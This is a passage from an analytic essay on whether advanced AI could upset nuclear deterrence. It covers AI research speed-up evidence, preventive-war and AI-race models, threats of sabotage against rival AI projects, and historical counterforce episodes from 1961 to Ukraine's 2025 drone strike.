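The third possibility is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas and ordinary elsewhere. Pruet and colleagues give cyber-security as an example. How much time a rival has depends on whether the AI's strong area matches a weakness in the rival's forces. A sudden advance in undersea sensing would threaten the United States more than Russia, which also has mobile launchers. A rival that watched only general measures of AI ability could miss such an advance, but a country that protects its weapons in several ways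 could probably survive one.

Recent progress looks closest to the spiky pattern. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in both fields, which makes it easy to train models by trial and error. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

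### How well AI does research in late 2026

Most of the evidence concerns research on AI itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours.

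The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour estimate could mean anything from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By that analysis, recent doublings represent more progress than many of the earlier ones.

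METR also assessed how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. Outsiders cannot examine much of the basis for these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also discloses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

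If AI alone caused a twofold speed-up, the bottleneck formula implies that it accelerated at least half of the work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the result as evidence against the strongest bottleneck theories, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. AI research is also unusually easy to speed up because its experiments run on computers, so a programme that needs ships, rockets and explosives should speed up by less.

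AI agents do less well in everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success in October ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures imply a time horizon of roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of the longest that METR measured.

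The gap between extrapolations from METR's chart and AI companies' internal data widens when the work has to be reliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, the extrapolations give time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's data suggest for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam leaves out Anthropic because it has published too little. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap. Even so, unreliable help would be a serious weakness in weapons research, where an error might go unnoticed until a test fails years later.

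Judgement is the other weak point. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Epoch AI graded models on its own regular work, including planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models averaged 65% against the standard expected of an employee. In November the best model reached 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the full standard on any task. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

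These results somewhat support the "normal technology" view. Pruet and colleagues quote two of its best-known proponents, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could even slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories and so keeping those theories in use. For example, a sonar program might fit a navy's recordings very well without capturing the physics, and then fail in unfamiliar water. At the other extreme, Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, again a tenfold speedup.

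The evidence so far is consistent with AI roughly doubling the speed of research, well short of a tenfold increase, and that is in the field best suited to AI, with people still choosing what to work on. But AI's success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, so its present weaknesses are a poor guide to the 2030s. The physical bottlenecks are a better reason to doubt that AI would speed up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, because they would remain even if AI became an excellent researcher.

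### How long a lead has to last

A lead in AI helps an attacker only until the rival catches up or finds a countermeasure. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China by about seven months. He expects Russia, which has no significant AI industry, to do military work with open models several years behind the best ones.

The faster research becomes, the larger the technological gap a given head start creates. Suppose two countries start with equal military science, and one speeds up its research by a factor of s and the other does the same after a lag. Once both have sped up, the gap stays at (s − 1) times the lag, measured in years of ordinary research.

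| Speed-up of research | Gap with a lag of 7 months | Gap with a lag of 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 5.3 | 2.5 years | 13 years |
| 10 | 5.3 years | 27 years |

If AI makes military research 1.8 times faster, a seven-month lead in AI is worth about half a year of military research, which is far too little for the leader to disarm a rival. A country three years behind could be in serious trouble if AI made research 5.3 times faster. The gap would also keep growing if the leader's AI helped to improve itself faster than the follower's did, which Pimpale considers likely.

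Rivals have several ways to shorten the lag. Pimpale thinks today's AI companies have similar abilities largely because researchers change employers and take secrets with them. He can easily imagine this changing if AI secrets become a matter of national security. A rival could also steal a model or a weapon design, or buy access to commercial AI. It might also rediscover a secret independently. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, the basis of secure communication online, and kept it secret, but other researchers rediscovered and published it years later. Pruet and colleagues expect capable AI to make such rediscoveries easier.

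How far a capability spreads also depends on how much computing power it needs. If it needs far more than anyone has used so far, perhaps only the United States and China could reach it. If it needs little, many states could, and any lead would be brief.

To use its lead, a country must deploy the new system before its rival can deploy a countermeasure. Its window equals the rival's lag plus the time the rival needs to field a countermeasure, minus the time the leader needs to field the system. Suppose the lag is seven months and a countermeasure takes two years. A missile defence that takes three years to build would arrive five months after the countermeasure, leaving no window. A new tracking program that takes three months to install would give the leader a window of 28 months.

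Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival. He assumes the leader could respond to each countermeasure in time, which seems plausible for software but less so for hardware. The leader would have to build and deploy every hardware response, while some of the rival's countermeasures, such as dispersing launchers or sending submarines to sea, need no research. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a defender does not need the most advanced technology to keep its forces survivable, and that the attacker has to overcome all of those forces at once.

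A window of advantage that came from software would also be harder for the attacker to exploit, because the program would be new. If the leader spent a year comparing the program's predictions with launchers it had located by other means, 16 of the 28 months would remain. Attacking without those tests would mean risking its own cities on a program with no track record.

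## Attack or build-up in anticipation of a rival's AI lead

A government that expects its rival to gain such a lead can attack while it is still strong, sabotage the rival's AI, or change its own nuclear forces so that the lead will matter less. Any of these could make war more likely years before AI reaches a capability threshold.

### Why promises of restraint fail

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so governments that agree on who would probably win should prefer a deal that divides things roughly as a war would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason such governments sometimes fight anyway. A state that is growing stronger can offer generous terms today, but it cannot credibly promise to keep offering them, because nobody could hold it to the promise later. The declining state may then prefer a preventive attack,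 fighting now because it expects to be weaker later.

In this argument, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. A stronger Russia might never have invaded, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Russia would have gained by promising restraint if anyone could have enforced the promise. Fearon does not think this alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and fear of decline made them more willing to take the chance that it would not.

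Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several kinds of war follow the same pattern. Fighting breaks out when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides together would lose by fighting. The advantage of striking first has a similar effect, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It concludes that the commitment problem contributes to a significant risk of war in the years before one state develops superintelligence.

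### How large a decline must be

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when a declining state gains by attacking. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and the rising state makes the offers. The declining state would win a war this year with probability p₁, and the winner would keep the prize for good. From next year, that probability falls to p₂. War would reduce the declining state's payoff by c a year from then on, and it values next year's gains at d times this year's.

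War now is worth (p₁ − c)/(1 − d) to the declining state. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer this year is the whole prize, worth 1. After that, the rising state will offer only just enough to prevent a war. The declining state therefore attacks if

(p₁ − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(p₂ − c)/(1 − d),

which simplifies to

d(p₁ − p₂) > (1 − d)(1 − p₁ + c).

The left side reflects the lasting loss from the decline, and the right side reflects the most that one more year of peace can bring. The table uses d = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.5.

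| Yearly cost of war (c) | Fall in the chance of winning that makes attack worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 or more, including 10 | No possible fall |

The last row needs an extra step because the simplified formula holds only while p₂ is at least as large as c. If war costs more than the declining state could expect to win, it would rather give up the whole prize than fight. The least it can get by waiting is then zero, so a further fall in its chances doesn't make waiting any worse. With these numbers, the cost of war barely affects the required fall until c reaches 0.4, at which point it rules out an attack.

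The speed of the decline also matters. With c at 0.2, a fall of 24 percentage points in a single year would make the declining state attack. If the same fall took twelve years, at two points a year, the rising state could keep the peace by giving up nearly half the prize in the first year and slightly less in each later year of the decline. Gradual AI progress therefore leaves room for a deal if its military effects are also gradual.

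### Nuclear retaliation as a brake

A war between nuclear powers could easily do each of them damage worth ten times the value of the prize. At c = 10, the declining state would not attack even if it were certain to lose the whole prize by waiting. Powell's version of the model, in which war permanently destroys a fixed share of the prize, gives a similar result. If that share is a fifth, a very patient state attacks when its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If the share is half, no fall is large enough to make it attack.

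The cost c is an expected value, so it depends on how likely retaliation is. If retaliation would do 100 times as much damage as the prize is worth, a 0.4% chance of it is enough to raise c to 0.4 and make the attack pointless. The declining state would have to be more than 99.6% sure of escaping retaliation, even if the war did it no other harm. This is slightly stricter than the 99% break-even success probability calculated earlier for calm conditions.

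The deterrent is much weaker for a government that thinks domination by its rival would be as bad as nuclear retaliation. In that case, c is the chance of retaliation, and an attack could make sense if that chance is below 40%. Whether an attack makes sense therefore depends heavily on what a country would actually lose by falling behind in AI.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think a country that lost the AI race but kept its nuclear deterrent would be much worse off but would survive. If China won, the United States could no longer count on winning proxy wars, and it probably could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. But it could still deter an invasion of its own territory. They also think arsenals may be hard for AI to disable, because the weapons are technologically simple, widely dispersed and not connected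 to networks. On this view, losing the race would not be bad enough to justify attacking a nuclear power.

Their argument is much less reassuring if the rival's AI is expected to remove the deterrent, since the rival could then take whatever it wanted. A nuclear attack would still be a terrible choice for the weaker side, because the rival could retaliate. The weaker government would be more likely to look for a way to stop the rival's AI without starting a nuclear war.

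### Two models of the AI race

Pruet and colleagues describe a simple case with two countries. One leads in AI and can race ahead or accept an agreement that preserves rough parity. The other is permanently behind and can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. The trailing country loses more by attacking than by waiting if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but it has a stronger reason to attack if they arrive abruptly.

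This fits the commitment model, with one correction: although abrupt progress makes the weaker country's chances fall further, attacking is still not worthwhile if the country would lose more from the war than it could by waiting. Pruet and colleagues make that comparison but do not discuss how nuclear retaliation affects it.

They also point out that the leader wants to keep its lead either way, because AI has non-military benefits. Under a parity agreement, it would give up economic growth as well as military power. Fearon notes that a rising state can still gain by giving away some of its new strength if this prevents an attack. European powers that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains for this reason. An AI leader could similarly share its models. Letting a rival use a model over the internet would be poor compensation, since the leader could cut off access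 at any time. Handing over the model itself would be much harder to reverse, so the rival would find it more convincing, but the leader would be less willing to do it.

Tan's model concerns a different decision: whether to deploy an AI system before it is safe. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence, which could do any intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability q the system is safe and produces a prize V, of which the other country receives a share S. If the system is unsafe, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The payoffs are

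leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower: SqV − (1 − q)D.

The catastrophe term appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. The country prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)q), however large D is. Suppose the winner takes everything, q is 0.5, I is 1 and D is 100. Each country would then rather lead than follow for any prize V above 2, but it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 102. Between 2 and 102, a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Doubling D extends the region to 202 but makes neither country more cautious. In the nuclear standoff that Tan also models, a larger D does deter.

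The cancellation depends on someone being certain to deploy. If both countries could wait, safety research would continue and the risk would fall. Tan discusses an earlier model of the choice before the race begins, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the gain from going first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) accepts that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but argues that this certainty is implausible and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. It also questions whether winning would bring complete domination. These objections are a good reason not to treat the suicide region as a forecast.

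Tan's main remedy is to share the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would have to receive about 49.5% of it to remove the incentive to deploy too early. A treaty could promise this, but a rising state cannot credibly commit to giving away half of what it wins in an all-or-nothing race. Tan also considers reliable monitoring, which would calm both sides while neither was close to success. But a country that saw its rival getting close might rush to deploy an unsafe system of its own.

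The model leaves out sabotage, which would make D matter to the decision again. With the same numbers and a prize of 50, leading is worth −26 and following is worth −50. If the country that is behind could reliably stop its rival's project at a 10% risk of a nuclear war valued at −100, sabotage would be worth −10, making it the best of the three options. Greater danger from AI projects therefore gives a country considerably more reason to attack its rival's project, but no more reason to hold back its own.

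### Deterring dominance by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this willingness to sabotage into a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If any state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, and a state that expected this would not try. The means range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. According to Pruet and colleagues, the proposal responds to the dangers that one state will dominate the rest and that a state will lose control of its own AI.

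The threat needs a clear threshold so that rivals know which projects would trigger an attack. One candidate is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. But companies are approaching this gradually. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and no particular percentage marks when the work becomes a bid for dominance. A low threshold would make ordinary commercial research a target, while a high one might leave too little time to act.

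The right threshold also depends on how a government weighs a rival's dominance against nuclear war. Suppose sabotage works half the time and carries a 5% risk of nuclear war. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, sabotage is worthwhile once a project seems more than 10% likely to bring dominance. At that level, about nine in ten of the projects it attacked would have been harmless. If it considers dominance only a tenth as bad as nuclear war, sabotage is never worthwhile. Rivals who weigh these dangers differently will also disagree about which threats to believe.

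Secrecy makes the problem worse. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) studied shifts in power that a state brings about through its own military investment. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters it, and peace holds. If they cannot, the state may be tempted to arm in secret, and rivals who know this may attack on suspicion. Their example is the United States' 2003 invasion of Iraq, which it justified by citing weapons programmes that Iraq turned out not to have. AI research could easily produce similar mistakes, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a chatbot or designing a sensor.

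Supporters can reply that the largest training runs need huge amounts of electricity and many chips, which satellites and spies can detect, and that staff may leak what they miss. This is a reasonable answer for projects that depend on unusual scale, but it is less convincing for an improved algorithm that runs on existing computers.

Sabotage might also provoke the war it is supposed to prevent. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would be an attack on a nuclear power's home territory. A covert cyberattack would be less provocative, but it might delay the project by only a few months, and the target could then spread the work across hidden or better-protected sites. If each act of sabotage delayed the project by a year and carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, a ten-year delay would carry a risk of about 40%.

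The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than the name suggests. A country with hidden submarines can retaliate after being attacked, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, so doubt about the rival's progress pushes it to act early. Supporters may accept this and argue that an unrestrained race or submission to the winner would be worse. That is a fair argument for keeping the threat in reserve while governments negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly favour cooperation and allow that carefully designed deterrence might support it. But the threat works best against large, visible projects, and the work behind a software lead would probably be neither large nor visible.

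### When belief matters before capability

A state may attack because it expects to decline, even if its rival's AI would have turned out to be useless. In the commitment model with c = 0.2, an expected fall of 8 percentage points in a state's chance of winning is enough to provoke an attack. If a government thought there was a 30% chance that its rival's AI would reduce the government's chance of winning by 30 points, it would expect an average fall of 9 points and would therefore attack.

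In 2017, RAND held three workshops with experts on AI and nuclear security. Drawing on these workshops, Geist and Lohn (2018) concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that a system for tracking missile launchers could be destabilising as soon as a rival believed it worked. They argue that even a modest improvement in combining data about launchers could undermine a state's sense of security, and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that fully worked. A fully working system would at least leave both sides certain of their positions, but the owner of a nearly effective one might trust it too much, and the rival might feel it had to use its missiles before losing them.

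The experts at the workshops disagreed about whether AI could track launchers well enough. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on AI-generated fakes, thought the defender could always fool the system. Geist and Lohn note that a defender who trusted this kind of deception could feel secure again. The workshops are good evidence of how informed people reacted to the possibility, but they predate most of the recent progress in AI.

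Rivals cannot easily correct each other's beliefs about AI. Fearon describes a similar problem before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders refused to compromise because they were confident of winning, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not have proved its strength without revealing the plans that its strength depended on. A state that can find its rival's launchers has the same problem, because proving it would show the rival what to fix. A state also has no way to prove that it cannot find them.

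Beliefs about a technology also tend to change faster than the technology does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz divides this process into three periods. During the hype period, people think a system works better than it does, and they stop looking for its errors. Disappointment then produces a trust gap, in which the system keeps improving but people trust it less than they should. Finally, people learn from experience what to expect of the system. Horowitz considers the hype period the most dangerous for strategic stability, because an armed force might take chances in a crisis if it believes it has a surveillance advantage that it lacks. The trust gap also carries a risk, since officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm.

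Horowitz applies these periods mainly to the people who use a system, but a rival's beliefs go through them too. If both countries are in a hype period about the same tracking system, its owner is tempted to rely on it, while the other country fears that its own missiles are vulnerable. A trust gap is calmer, though it can end suddenly. One successful test might convince both governments within weeks that a system they had dismissed works. The military balance would then seem to shift abruptly, even though the software had improved slowly for years. Horowitz presents the three periods as a rough guide, noting that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype.

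### Larger arsenals, faster launches and automatic retaliation

Between nuclear powers, an attack is so dangerous that fear of a rival's AI is more likely to make the weaker country change its nuclear forces than to start a war directly. The simplest change is to build more weapons. A country that wants ten launchers to survive a first strike needs 100 if the attacker can destroy 90% of them, 200 if it can destroy 95%, and 1,000 if it can destroy 99%. If AI halved the attacker's failure rate every year, the defender would have to double its force every year.

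No country could keep that up for long. Powell identifies a second route to war, in which a state may prefer to fight because paying for deterrence for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. The prospect of nuclear retaliation makes such a war unlikely between peers, so a government that could not afford enough new weapons would probably look for cheaper protection.

Russia has already made choices of this kind, according to Geist and Lohn. Around 2000 it planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Its leaders then feared that the United States would learn to find the mobile missiles, and Russia began developing the silo-based Sarmat. A silo would probably not survive an American first strike, so Russia might have to launch Sarmat during the attack. Fear of losing its best retaliatory weapons pushed Russia towards a weapon that is more useful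 for a first strike and a more tempting target. Geist and Lohn also interpret the Poseidon torpedo, which Russian television revealed in November 2015, as a response to American counterforce and missile defence, based partly on a lively debate in Russia's military press. This is reasonable evidence of fear, but it does not distinguish worries about AI from older worries about missile defence.

Launching on warning costs much less than building missiles, but it endangers both sides. Suppose each of two countries faces a 1% yearly risk of a disarming strike. Launching on warning halves that risk but adds a 0.4% yearly chance of a mistaken launch, which would devastate both countries. If only one country adopts the policy, its own risk falls to 0.9% and its rival's rises to 1.4%. The rival can then reduce its risk to 1.3% by doing the same, but this raises the first country's risk to 1.3% too.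 Both then face a higher risk than the original 1%, as in Schelling's analysis of warning systems.

A frightened government could go further and make retaliation automatic. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter before choosing a version that leaves the decision to officers. Goldstein and Salib suggest that advanced AI could revive the idea. A country might allow more people to order a launch, in case drones killed the president. It might also build a system that fires unless the government sends it a coded signal at regular intervals. In the most extreme case, a weak state could threaten to explode a hidden stockpile and ruin the global climate.

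Fearon does not discuss systems that retaliate automatically unless the government keeps sending a signal, but his analysis contains an argument for them. The declining state attacks early partly because it cannot commit itself to fight later, when giving way would be easier. Automatic retaliation would supply that commitment and give the state less reason to attack now. But the system would have to work perfectly for decades. If the government sent one signal a day and each had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of an accidental nuclear war within 30 years would be about 1%. An attacker that stole the code could also keep sending the signal and prevent retaliation.

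Most governments would probably refuse to give up this much control. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the United States, China, Britain and France have said they will not hand key decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, though Russia is not among them. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control these weapons. Horowitz expects the temptation to be strongest in countries that doubt their second-strike capability, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan. Authoritarian leaders might also like a system with fewer officers who could disobey an order. He suggests an agreement to keep humans in control of launch decisions, but recognises that the least secure countries would have the most reason to stay out.

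Limits on weapons may be easier to agree on than limits on software. Geist and Lohn describe RAND calculations showing that an attacker able to track a launcher would still need three large submarine warheads, with a ten-minute flight, to be confident of destroying it. One or two cruise missiles fired from close by could do the same. An agreement to keep such missiles away from a rival's launchers would therefore protect the launchers even if tracking improved. Inspectors can also check the position of a missile battery much more easily than the purpose of a computer program.

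### What drives China's build-up

China's build-up might be the largest current example of a country arming itself against a threat it expects. Geist and Lohn write that Russia and China both appear to believe the United States is trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces, and that this alarms Chinese planners because China relies so heavily on mobile missiles. Geist and Lohn give much more detail about Russia's fears than about China's.

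This explanation, which Bracken also suggested, fits China's new forces fairly well. A country that worried about AI finding its mobile launchers would want some weapons that did not depend on hiding. China has built silos, and an attacker that aimed two warheads at each of its 343 silo launchers would need 686 warheads, more than a third of the number the United States has deployed. China's warning satellites would also help it launch from the silos before they were hit.

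But the same silos would also suit a government that wanted more prestige, or more freedom to use force in Asia without fearing American nuclear threats. The nuclear role of the shorter-range DF-26 is harder to explain as protection against an American first strike. By Wu's account, China also tolerated a small and vulnerable arsenal for decades, so vulnerability alone cannot explain why it began to build so quickly. Either its leaders came to expect something worse, or the country's wealth and ambitions had grown.

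There is moderate evidence that China wants a force more likely to survive an American attack, but only weak evidence that AI is the reason, because more accurate warheads and better missile defences would raise the same fear and lead China to build the same silos. Arms-control limits on American tracking and missile defence could slow the build-up if Chinese leaders mainly fear those capabilities, but if they mainly want greater influence, the limits would weaken American forces and have little effect on the build-up.

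## Past periods when one side could threaten the other's nuclear forces

Countries have lived with serious threats to their nuclear forces before. Three times since 1960, the United States had, or seemed to have, the means to destroy much of a rival's arsenal, and in 2025 Ukraine destroyed part of Russia's. None of these cases led to a nuclear attack.

### The first-strike study of 1961

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers until December to accept a treaty that would have changed the status of West Berlin. His nuclear position was weak. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Learning from the Missile Crisis*, both governments knew that the Soviet Union had only 20 or 30 intercontinental missiles of unreliable design. The American Prospect (1994) says the United States had 185, but the American war plan listed only 79 and relied mainly on more than 1,200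 bombers.

That plan, SIOP-62, had one target list for every kind of war. If the United States launched everything, it expected to kill 54% of the Soviet population. The attack would be so large that Soviet commanders would probably notice it in time to fire back. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in the White House, asked in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) whether a president would order such an attack after losing a three-division battle in Germany. He proposed a much smaller first strike.

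Kaysen counted 88 points to hit: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases from which they could fly on to America, and 16 points at missile sites. The first wave would attack the home bases and missile sites. Some of these were close enough together for one bomber to hit two, so 41 bombers could cover all 62 points, and he added 14 to allow for losses on the way. The bombers would fly in low from many directions and drop their bombs within 15 minutes. He thought this raid would probably kill between 500,000 and a million Soviet citizens. The United States would hold back most of its force and threaten Soviet cities with it to discourage retaliation.

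Kaysen claimed only "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success". The Soviet Union might have missile sites he had not counted, bombers in the air or submarines at sea. Even a few megatons on American cities would kill 5 to 13 million people. SIOP-62 assumed an average 87% chance that at least one weapon would explode at each aim point. If the same figure applied to Kaysen's raid and failures were independent, the chance of hitting all 16 missile aim points would be about 11%.

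The raid also depended on surprise. *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr, 2001) cites a report to Kennedy that Soviet crews on routine standby would need up to three hours to launch, but crews on alert with fuelled missiles would need only five to ten minutes. Kaysen designed his raid for a war over Berlin that had already begun, when the crews would probably be on alert and so able to fire before the last bombs fell.

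Kennedy asked his commanders whether a limited first strike was feasible. On 20 September General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told him that if nuclear war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the key Soviet targets. But Power doubted the intelligence estimate of only about 20 Soviet launch pads and wanted to resume spy flights to check. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff tacitly rejected Kaysen's limited option, which left Kennedy with the massive option.

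Khrushchev dropped his Berlin deadline on 17 October 1961. Four days later, a senior Pentagon official gave a speech implying that Washington knew how few missiles he had. The speech came too late to explain his retreat, but he already knew that his forces were weaker.

The outcome is weak evidence of what Kennedy would have done if Western troops had lost a battle, because no battle took place. Kaysen argued that by that point peace might no longer be possible, leaving a choice between his raid and SIOP-62. The break-even success probability falls in a severe crisis for the same reason.

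Historians still disagree about how strong the American position was, and *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* summarises the dispute. Richard Betts argues that the United States could never have limited Soviet retaliation after it lost its nuclear monopoly, while Daryl Press thinks any such ability ended by the early 1960s. Marc Trachtenberg and Frank Gavin find that Kennedy's administration believed it had an edge until shortly before his death in 1963, and based its policy on that belief.

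### Trailing Soviet submarines

From the 1960s the United States could find many of the Soviet Union's ballistic missile submarines. Their early missiles had a short range, so submarines based in the western Soviet Union had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten America. The US Navy listened for them through a network of seabed hydrophones called SOSUS.

SOSUS relied on the fact that sound can carry for hundreds of miles in deep water. Sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises. Sound waves bend towards the layer where they travel slowest and stay trapped there. Its hydrophones showed roughly where a Soviet submarine was, and an American attack submarine then found and followed it, sometimes for its entire patrol. If the American submarine lost contact, SOSUS and patrol aircraft could often find the target again. In 1970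 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet submarines they were following.

In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. The Soviet navy could protect them there, and sound did not travel as far in the shallow water as in the deep ocean. The US Navy responded by following some submarines from port, towing long sonar arrays behind ships and developing temporary networks of sensors. It also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Soviet leaders had a spy ring inside the US Navy, and their behaviour suggests that they took the threat to their submarines seriously.

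Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. But by then, sinking them all would not have disarmed the Soviet Union. Lieber and Press (2016) write in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that a disarming strike by either superpower had become impossible by the mid-1960s because both had so many weapons of so many kinds.

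The case is therefore poor evidence about how a government behaves when it can disarm a peer, but better evidence that outsiders can underestimate a secret capability. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it inconceivable that a navy could secretly trail a whole fleet for long, and many civilian analysts doubted that the US Navy could hunt submarines near Soviet ports. However, the best evidence that they were wrong comes from naval officers' recollections, and much of the record remains classified.

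### The claim of nuclear primacy in 2006

In 2006, Lieber and Press modeled an American first strike on Russia, which they considered the hardest case. They argued that better accuracy had made success conceivable, and that similar models had shown a disarming strike to be impossible during the Cold War. They called the new American position nuclear primacy.

Ten years later they thought they had, if anything, understated American capabilities. But they revised their account of American aims and said the United States was seeking "strategic primacy", an ability to defeat a rival's nuclear forces by any means, including missile defence, submarine hunting and cyberattacks.

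Some critics replied that Washington had no such aim and was reducing the role of nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press pointed to official programmes for defeating weapons of mass destruction, and argued that protecting oneself from a rival's weapons and neutralising its deterrent are the same activity. This argument is persuasive for North Korea but much less so for Russia, because a programme that could stop a few missiles might do very little against hundreds. Other critics thought conventional weapons could serve the same purpose, or that discussing the subject would encourage Russia and China to arm. Lieber and Press answered that both countries already followed American capabilities closely.

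Their argument rested on accurate weapons, better sensors and smaller arsenals. The point about accuracy has held up well, but the point about sensors remains unproven for large countries. Ludvik (2017) notes in *Article Review 88*, a review of their later work, that they had to rely on Cold War data to judge submarines and that their results for North Korea's roads do not carry over to Russia or China. China's arsenal has also grown since 2006, when it had about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States. Lewis now counts 400 Chinese intercontinental missiles.

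The United States did not act as if it believed it could safely disarm Russia. It avoided fighting Russia when Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Washington may have doubted that a strike would work, or may have thought that none of these disputes was worth the attempt, and the record is consistent with either explanation.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

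On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but two American officials told Reuters that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. The targets included long-range bombers that Russia uses to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine but that can also carry nuclear ones. Ukraine's security service said that AI helped guide drones that lost contact with their operators.

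Russia's nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on critical military sites if the attack would disrupt nuclear retaliation. Russia nevertheless responded with conventional missiles and drones.

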